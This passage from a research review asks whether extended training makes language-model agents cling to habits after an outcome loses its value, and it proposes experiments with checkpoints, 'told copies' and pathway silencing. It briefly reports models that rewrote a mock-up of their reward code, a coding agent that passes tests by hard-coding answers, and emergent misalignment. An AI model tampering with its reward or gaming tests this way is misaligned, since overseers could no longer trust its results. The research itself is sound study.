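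When the researchers repeated the requirement at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. At least some of the failures therefore occurred because the instruction lost influence over a long response, which is easier to fix than a lasting habit.

Instructions about how to reason seem even harder for these models to follow. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked several open models to reason in a particular language or format, and none complied in more than 25% of cases. The paper does not compare the models with earlier checkpoints, so its results do not show that training caused the failure.

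Reward training can also improve instruction following if the rewards depend on it. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), such training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's score by 16.5 percentage points on IFEval, a benchmark of requirements that a program can check. In *SciIF* (2026), Qwen3-8B followed instructions better after reinforcement learning on scientific requirements. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 83.1% on a similar benchmark, IFBench, after about 180 steps of training on instructions. Its model followed instructions better when it reasoned first, so long reasoning does not always make a model less responsive.

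*SEIF* (2026) provides a rare comparison of different amounts of reward training. A 7-billion-parameter model went through three rounds of reinforcement learning on instructions. Its IFEval score rose from 73.9 before training to 77.4 with one epoch per round, 77.1 with two and 75.8 with three. On the other five benchmarks, two epochs per round gave the best result of the three. Longer training may have undone some of the gain on IFEval, but even after the longest schedule the model followed instructions better than before training. The distribution of training also mattered, as the score reached 78.6 with three epochs in the first round and one in each of the others.

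An instruction to avoid commas adds a second demand to a maths problem but leaves the solution just as valuable. A model that solves the problem and uses commas has failed to follow an instruction, but it has not kept pursuing a worthless outcome.

### Familiar solutions to altered problems

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 84 altered maths problems and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle asks how to measure exactly three gallons of water with jugs that hold two, three, four and five gallons. The answer is to fill the three-gallon jug, but the wording resembles a well-known puzzle that takes several steps. Another problem described a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile". A model took this to mean temporarily infertile and gave the usual Fibonacci answer for a growing population.

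To separate failures to understand the altered condition from failures to follow it, the researchers used another language model to judge whether each response showed an understanding of the condition. Among the responses that did, Qwen3-32B solved 74.3% of the puzzles with extended reasoning off and 38.3% with it on. Both modes use the same weights, so the difference must come from how the model reasoned during the test. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the amount of training matters.

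According to Keramati and colleagues' speed-accuracy theory, an agent that deliberates more should depend less on habit. In these experiments, more deliberation often seemed to have the opposite effect. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its score rose from 33.3% to 53.7% on altered competition problems and fell from 75.4% to 31.1% on the original ones. But OpenAI's o4-mini did better on the altered problems with medium reasoning effort than with low effort. More deliberation can evidently lead a model back to a familiar solution or away from one, so longer reasoning in a language model is not a reliable equivalent of goal-directed control.

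Comparisons between models with different training are less clear. DeepSeek V3 solved 66.2% of the puzzles it had understood, compared with 51.7% for its reasoning counterpart, R1. For Qwen2.5-32B and its counterpart QwQ-32B, the figures were almost equal, at 40.9% and 39.1%. Across all responses, QwQ-32B did better, with 38.4% against 30.2%, because it understood the altered condition far more often. Scoring only the responses that passed the comprehension check therefore compares the two models on different sets of responses.

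Some of the scores may also reflect errors in the answer key. One of the sample problems asks for every x that satisfies

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2

The answer key lists 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. A model that correctly answered 3 would lose the mark. The maths set containing this problem has only 50 questions, so each error in the key can shift a score by two percentage points.

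The models often dismissed an unusual condition as a typing error or a mistranslation. This resembles Garrett and colleagues' planner, which assigned the devaluation to a separate situation. A model that mistakes an altered puzzle for the original can give the familiar answer even while pursuing the correct one. Telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no errors raised its scores somewhat, which fits this explanation, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. As in the previous experiments, the user still wanted a correct solution, so no outcome had lost its value.

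### Changing a model by further training

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of longer pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it scored about 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. The researchers found no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

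Springer and colleagues found that the longer-trained model was more fragile, rather than too rigid to change. In controlled experiments with models of 15 million to 90 million parameters, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to these models.

They explain this with a simple linear network that learns one feature of the data at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the error by σ², but it also gives noise another way to disrupt the output. The net change in the error after noise is roughly

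σ × (c − σ)

where c depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network. If c is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the error by 0.5, while learning a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Long pretraining adds more and more weak features, so beyond some point the model gets better by itself but worse after a change to its weights. This fragility is not a habit, but it could still spoil a devaluation that works through weight updates, because the same updates might damage a long-trained model's general abilities.

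In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) also lengthened fine-tuning, training Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as answering safely or writing positive film reviews. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour performed better at first, but deteriorated faster during the opposite training and ended up worse. If extra training had made the behaviour habitual, it should have lasted longest in these models.

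Ji and colleagues argue that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. To support this, they repeated the test on checkpoints of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The more pretraining a model had received, the faster its desired behaviour declined at first and the more slowly it changed afterwards. Training length therefore affected persistence, but the behaviour that persisted came from pretraining. The fragility that Springer and colleagues describe could also account for the rapid initial decline.

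A second argument in the paper is weaker. The researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on the others' responses. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses produced a lower error than the reverse. They take this as evidence that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. But the two directions used different texts, and the earlier checkpoints' responses may have been easier to predict. Some differences were also tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

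Like the plasticity experiments, these two studies concern retraining, not how a model with fixed weights responds to a message about an outcome.

### Whether preferred outcomes affect effort

A devaluation test needs an outcome whose value already affects behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, examined this in seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Each model repeatedly chose between two outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups of people or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes for each model and predict 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking.

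The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. One version of the prompt named an outcome that the model had ranked highly, and the other named one from the bottom third of its ranking. Three other language models compared the results without seeing which outcome the prompt had named.

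Excluding ties, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Treating the win percentages as response rates would give a devaluation index of (51.2 − 48.8)/100, or about 0.02, which leaves almost no sensitivity for extra training to reduce.

When the prompt urged the models to try hard, their work won 76.8% of comparisons against work from the ordinary prompt, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%. The lack of an effect from preferred outcomes was therefore not due to models already working at their limit or judges missing differences.

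The models did produce worse work when success would fund a cause that the researchers had chosen as harmful. That work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work from a prompt that mentioned no outcome. The corresponding index would be 0.19, which leaves some room for a decline. But the researchers deliberately chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have been reacting to objectionable wording without weighing what their success would lead to. A devaluation test would have to distinguish a reaction to wording from sensitivity to the outcome.

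These results concern the models' own apparent preferences, but most agents work towards goals that users set. The models' response to urging shows that instructions can strongly affect effort even when promised outcomes do not. Telling a model that a result no longer earns points could therefore reveal much more sensitivity to devaluation than a test based on the model's own preferences. The experimenter would need to confirm this at the first checkpoint.

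Even with an assigned goal, a model may not do as well as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this in simulated tasks with wooden blocks. They first tested each model on parts of a task, such as estimating the height of one block, and used the results to predict how well it could do on the whole. They define goal-directedness as

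(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

A model's goal-directedness is 0.75 if it earns 16 points on a task where random choices would earn 10 and full use of its abilities would earn 18. The models date from early 2025 or before, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. They often measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in building a tower, and encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat.

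The measure accounts for ability, so it could help researchers compare checkpoints that differ in skill. But "goal-directed" means something different here than in the devaluation literature. A model that built the tallest possible tower purely out of habit would score 1, yet it might keep building after the user said that height no longer mattered.

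## A proposed experiment on copies of one agent

In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed an experiment that would use identical copies of one agent and make an outcome worthless after both short and long training. None of the fine-tuning experiments made an outcome worthless at both points.

The proposal is motivated by psychiatry and starts from a study by Gillan and colleagues. In that study, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned rewarded responses as well as healthy people did but knew less about which outcome each response earned. When the experimenters told participants that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients were more likely than the healthy participants to keep responding for them. Repetition may have made the patients' habits too strong, or their goal-directed control may have been weak. An artificial agent could show whether either mechanism is enough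 to produce the behaviour, though not which one operates in patients. The distinction also matters for artificial agents, because their insensitivity results from long training only if excess habit causes it.

### Brief and extended training of identical copies

In the proposed experiment, an agent earns rewards by responding correctly to each cue. After brief or extended training, each copy of the agent undergoes either a silent devaluation in a separate phase or an announced one. Each copy then takes a test without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber derive three predictions from each explanation.

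| Test | Excess habit | Weak goal-directed control |
|---|---|---|
| Brief against extended training | Insensitive only after extended training | Similarly insensitive after both |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Intact | Impaired |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | Restores sensitivity | Does not restore it |

Silencing means switching off the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response. If a strong habit was overriding a working goal-directed system, the agent should respond to the devaluation once the habit is gone. If the goal-directed system was weak to begin with, removing the habit would not repair it. The idea comes from research on learned helplessness, where two explanations fitted decades of behavioural experiments equally well. Researchers could tell them apart only after Amat and colleagues silenced one region of rats' brains.

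Some evidence from people favours weak goal-directed control. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, participants who knew which response earned which outcome were more likely to be goal-directed, while knowing which response went with which cue did not predict habit. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* reports that people who relied less on model-based learning formed more habits. But these are differences between people, and they don't predict what extra training will do to an agent.

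The predictions for excess habit also fit other theories. An agent that had stopped planning in order to save time would become insensitive to devaluation only after long training, would still predict correctly what its actions earn, and might plan again if its fast response were switched off. A planner that treats the devaluation as belonging to a separate situation would also match the first two predictions, but it has no habit to switch off.

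Researchers should analyse silent and announced devaluation separately. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) examined a language model before and after reinforcement learning in a maze. It used a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked good and bad outcomes when a sentence announced them. Without the announcement, the signal along this direction was about three quarters weaker before training and 60% weaker after it. Training can therefore change the gap between how a model represents announced and unannounced outcomes.

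### Why a language model needs a told copy

Unlike a rat, a language model has probably been trained on descriptions of overtraining experiments, and it may continue a long record of rewarded presses in the way those descriptions suggest. Reward training could also strengthen a character that the model learned from text, such as someone who acts out of habit.

Schulz and Scheuber propose comparing the trained copy with a "told copy", which is the same model before the reward training. Researchers put the training examples, or a description of the training history, in the told copy's prompt and give it the same devaluation test. If the told copy also ignores the devaluation, reading about the training is enough to produce the effect, and the experiment can't distinguish a trained habit from an imitation of one. If only the trained copy ignores it, the training had an effect that reading about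 it did not. Researchers must first show that the told copy can use this kind of description on another task, because a small model may be unable to.

A match is plausible. Earlier researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples could make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues produced such misbehaviour in four families of models just by putting narrow examples in the prompt (*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*).

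If the copies differ, the result is harder to interpret, because models use information in a prompt more flexibly than information from training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts in both ways. After fine-tuning on sentences that named a fictional celebrity and then gave a description, the model almost never picked the right name when given the description. It was nearly always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt. A told copy might therefore stay sensitive to devaluation because it read its history in a prompt. But that advantage should be present even after brief training, so researchers can check whether the gap between the told and trained copies widens as training lengthens.

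Schulz and Scheuber also suggest asking language models from other developers to predict the results in advance. They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and less anxious ones after a relaxation text. Three models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. If models can also predict that overtrained agents will ignore a devaluation, finding this pattern would not count as evidence of a human-like habit. The silencing test avoids this problem because it changes the network and leaves the text unchanged. Another option is to repeat the experiment on an agent never trained on language.

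### What the audit of 43 studies found

Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. Only six produced a state solely through the results of the machine's own actions, such as rewards or failures, with no text describing the state. Two of the six used language models. In one, Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks whose reward the models could earn without doing the task. In a small but measurable share of cases, the models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward.

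*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) provides a useful template for a devaluation experiment. Schulz trained 16 pairs of copies of a small language model on the same answers, in the same order and with the same number of rewards. In each pair, one copy's rewards always followed a particular sequence of answers, while the other's went to episodes chosen regardless of the answers. Schulz then cleared the prompt and reset the optimiser, so that only the weights carried over. In all 16 pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned a new task faster.

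Neither study included a told copy. None of the audited studies that used a machine trained on text tested whether extrapolation from that text could explain the results. In 13 studies, the data favoured some explanation other than a human-like process. In 12 of those, a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

Two language models classified the audit's 43 studies and agreed on 41, but no human coder checked their work. The search relied largely on psychiatric terms, which machine-learning researchers rarely use, so it may have missed other states that arose from consequences alone.

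### Controls for training length

Researchers should save several checkpoints, starting when performance levels off. Comparing only one brief run with one long run could be misleading, because sensitivity can rise before it falls, as it did in Iguchi and colleagues' rats. Researchers can test a copy of each checkpoint without affecting the rest of the training, which is impossible with a rat. Some suitable models are already public. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo 2 7B released a checkpoint after each stage of its later training, but those stages differ in kind as well as length. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists six numbered checkpoints of the Instruct version, from 60 to 360. These would be good for trying out the method, but a proper test needs a task with an outcome that researchers can devalue.

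The comparison requires the agent to perform equally well at every checkpoint, but how it works may still change between checkpoints. *Position* (2026) gives the example of two coding agents that pass the same tests, one by fixing the fault and the other by hard-coding answers to the failing cases.

Each copy also needs its own check that the devaluation worked, since a weak devaluation can look like a habit, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found in people. Researchers can offer each copy both outcomes directly, without the trained cues, and see which it chooses.

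Researchers should also ask in several ways what the agent knows about its actions, since it may fail one question and answer another. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a model to leave five ingredients out of its recipes. It avoided all five for about 90% of dishes, but when asked to list what it avoided, it named even fewer of them than before training. It still predicted its own recipes fairly well when asked which ingredients it would use. A model might likewise fail to say which response earns a coin and still use that knowledge when it acts. Lampinen and colleagues' results also suggest that a model trained to press left and then receive a coin may not be able to work backward from the coin to the response.

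The agent should be able to earn two different outcomes, as in many animal experiments. Free choice between equally good outcomes may preserve sensitivity to devaluation, so each response should have its own cue, as in Bar Or and Klavir's mouse experiment. Each response should also incur a small penalty. Otherwise the agent would lose nothing by continuing to work for a worthless outcome, and its persistence would not show that it is insensitive to devaluation.

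Finally, some copies should stop practising the original task at the first checkpoint and train on a neutral task for as many further updates as the other copies receive. If they become insensitive too, practice on the original task is not the cause. Schulz's results suggest that rewards in the neutral task should also depend on the agent's answers. Otherwise, the two groups may learn at different speeds, which could affect a silent devaluation that works through further training.

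The two kinds of training should also offer similar chances to gain by changing course. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning in a puzzle game. Whether the training made them less likely to change course depended on how often the right action succeeded before training and how much experience of its success the training provided.

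### An invented set of results

Suppose a language-model agent plays a text game. When a green lamp is on, pressing the left button earns a silver token, and when a blue lamp is on, pressing the right button earns a gold one. The agent can also wait, and each press carries a small penalty. Its performance levels off at 97% correct after 1,000 updates. Researchers save the agent at four points in training, devalue one of the tokens, freeze the weights and test how often the agent presses for each token. They repeat this with several independently trained agents and obtain the following average devaluation indices.

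| Agent and type of devaluation | 1,000 updates | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game, announced | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Trained on the game, silent | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Neutral data after 1,000 updates, announced | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Told copy with a history of this length, announced | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Trained on the game, pathway silenced, announced | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

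In the first row, the agent presses for the valued token 96% of the time at every checkpoint, while its pressing for the devalued token rises from 24% to 84%. Weak goal-directed control alone cannot explain this rise, because it would produce a similar index at every checkpoint. A stronger general preference for pressing cannot explain it either, because pressing for the valued token does not increase. On the log-odds scale, the effect of devaluation shrinks from 4.3 to 1.5.

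The silent devaluation barely affects the agent at any checkpoint, perhaps because the agent never connects the separate phase with the buttons. If the researchers had used only this version, they would have found no effect of training length, because the agent had almost no sensitivity to lose.

Copies that trained on neutral data stay sensitive, so the number of updates alone does not explain the decline. Copies given a description of long training also stay sensitive, so the description is not enough to cause the decline. Their index is close to the trained agent's after 1,000 updates, so a general advantage of reading a history over learning from it cannot explain the later gap.

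Outside the game, the researchers offer the agent both tokens for free, and it chooses the valued one 98% of the time at every checkpoint, so the devaluation has taken hold. It also correctly answers 95% of questions about which button earns which token, so it has not lost that knowledge. Telling the most heavily trained agent that the devaluation applies to the lamp game raises its index only from 0.07 to 0.08, so it is unlikely that the agent had assumed the devaluation did not apply there.

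Silencing the cue-to-response pathway restores the final index to 0.56, while silencing a random part of the same size leaves it at 0.08. Evidently, the rest of the network can still use the token's new value, and the trained response was overriding it. Excess habit would produce this result. But the agent may have stopped planning because planning was no longer worth the time, or repetition may have strengthened the response directly. The researchers would need to record how much the agent deliberates at each checkpoint to separate these explanations.

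If the other explanation is right and goal-directed control is weak, the first row might show 0.07 at every checkpoint, the agent would often confuse the two buttons' outcomes, and silencing the pathway would change little.

### Finding a habit to silence

The silencing test assumes that researchers can find a cue-to-response pathway and switch it off without disabling the rest of the agent. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that this is rarely possible in current networks, because the same components take part in many computations.

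Research on how language models handle false statements illustrates the problem. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) distinguished "memory heads", which retrieve what a model learned in training, from "context heads", which retrieve what the prompt says. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that a head's role could change with the prompt. Of the four heads that acted most strongly as context heads when the prompt contained one false sentence about a capital city, two acted as memory heads when it contained a longer, coherent false passage.

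Switching off several heads together did not reliably help either. With the longer passages, switching off the most effective head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. These experiments concern facts rather than habits, but an announced devaluation creates a similar conflict between what the model learned in training and the information in its prompt. A pathway that produces the trained response in ordinary play could therefore have a different effect once the devaluation message is in the prompt.

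Planning can be just as hard to isolate. Bush and colleagues could read their Sokoban agent's plans about equally well from all three of its layers, so there was no separate planning layer to switch off or spare.

Researchers could instead build an agent with separate parts. In *When to Plan* (2026), a controller chooses between a reactive policy and a planner, and silencing the reactive policy would be straightforward. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to create such a division during training by controlling which data can update which weights, so that a chosen part of the network learns a behaviour and researchers can later remove that part. Researchers could use this method to confine everything the agent learns after the first checkpoint to one part.

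However, removing that part would largely return the agent to its first checkpoint, so it would almost certainly become sensitive again. This would confirm that the extra practice caused the insensitivity, which the comparison with neutral training would already have shown. It would not show that an ordinary network keeps its habits separate from its knowledge of outcomes.

If researchers cannot separate the components, Schulz and Scheuber would rely only on behavioural results that other language models had failed to predict. That rule is sensible for claims about human compulsion but stricter than a developer needs. In the invented example, the agent's index falls from 0.60 to 0.07 with practice on the game and stays near 0.60 with neutral training. This result would be a reason to test the finished agent again even if every forecast had predicted it.
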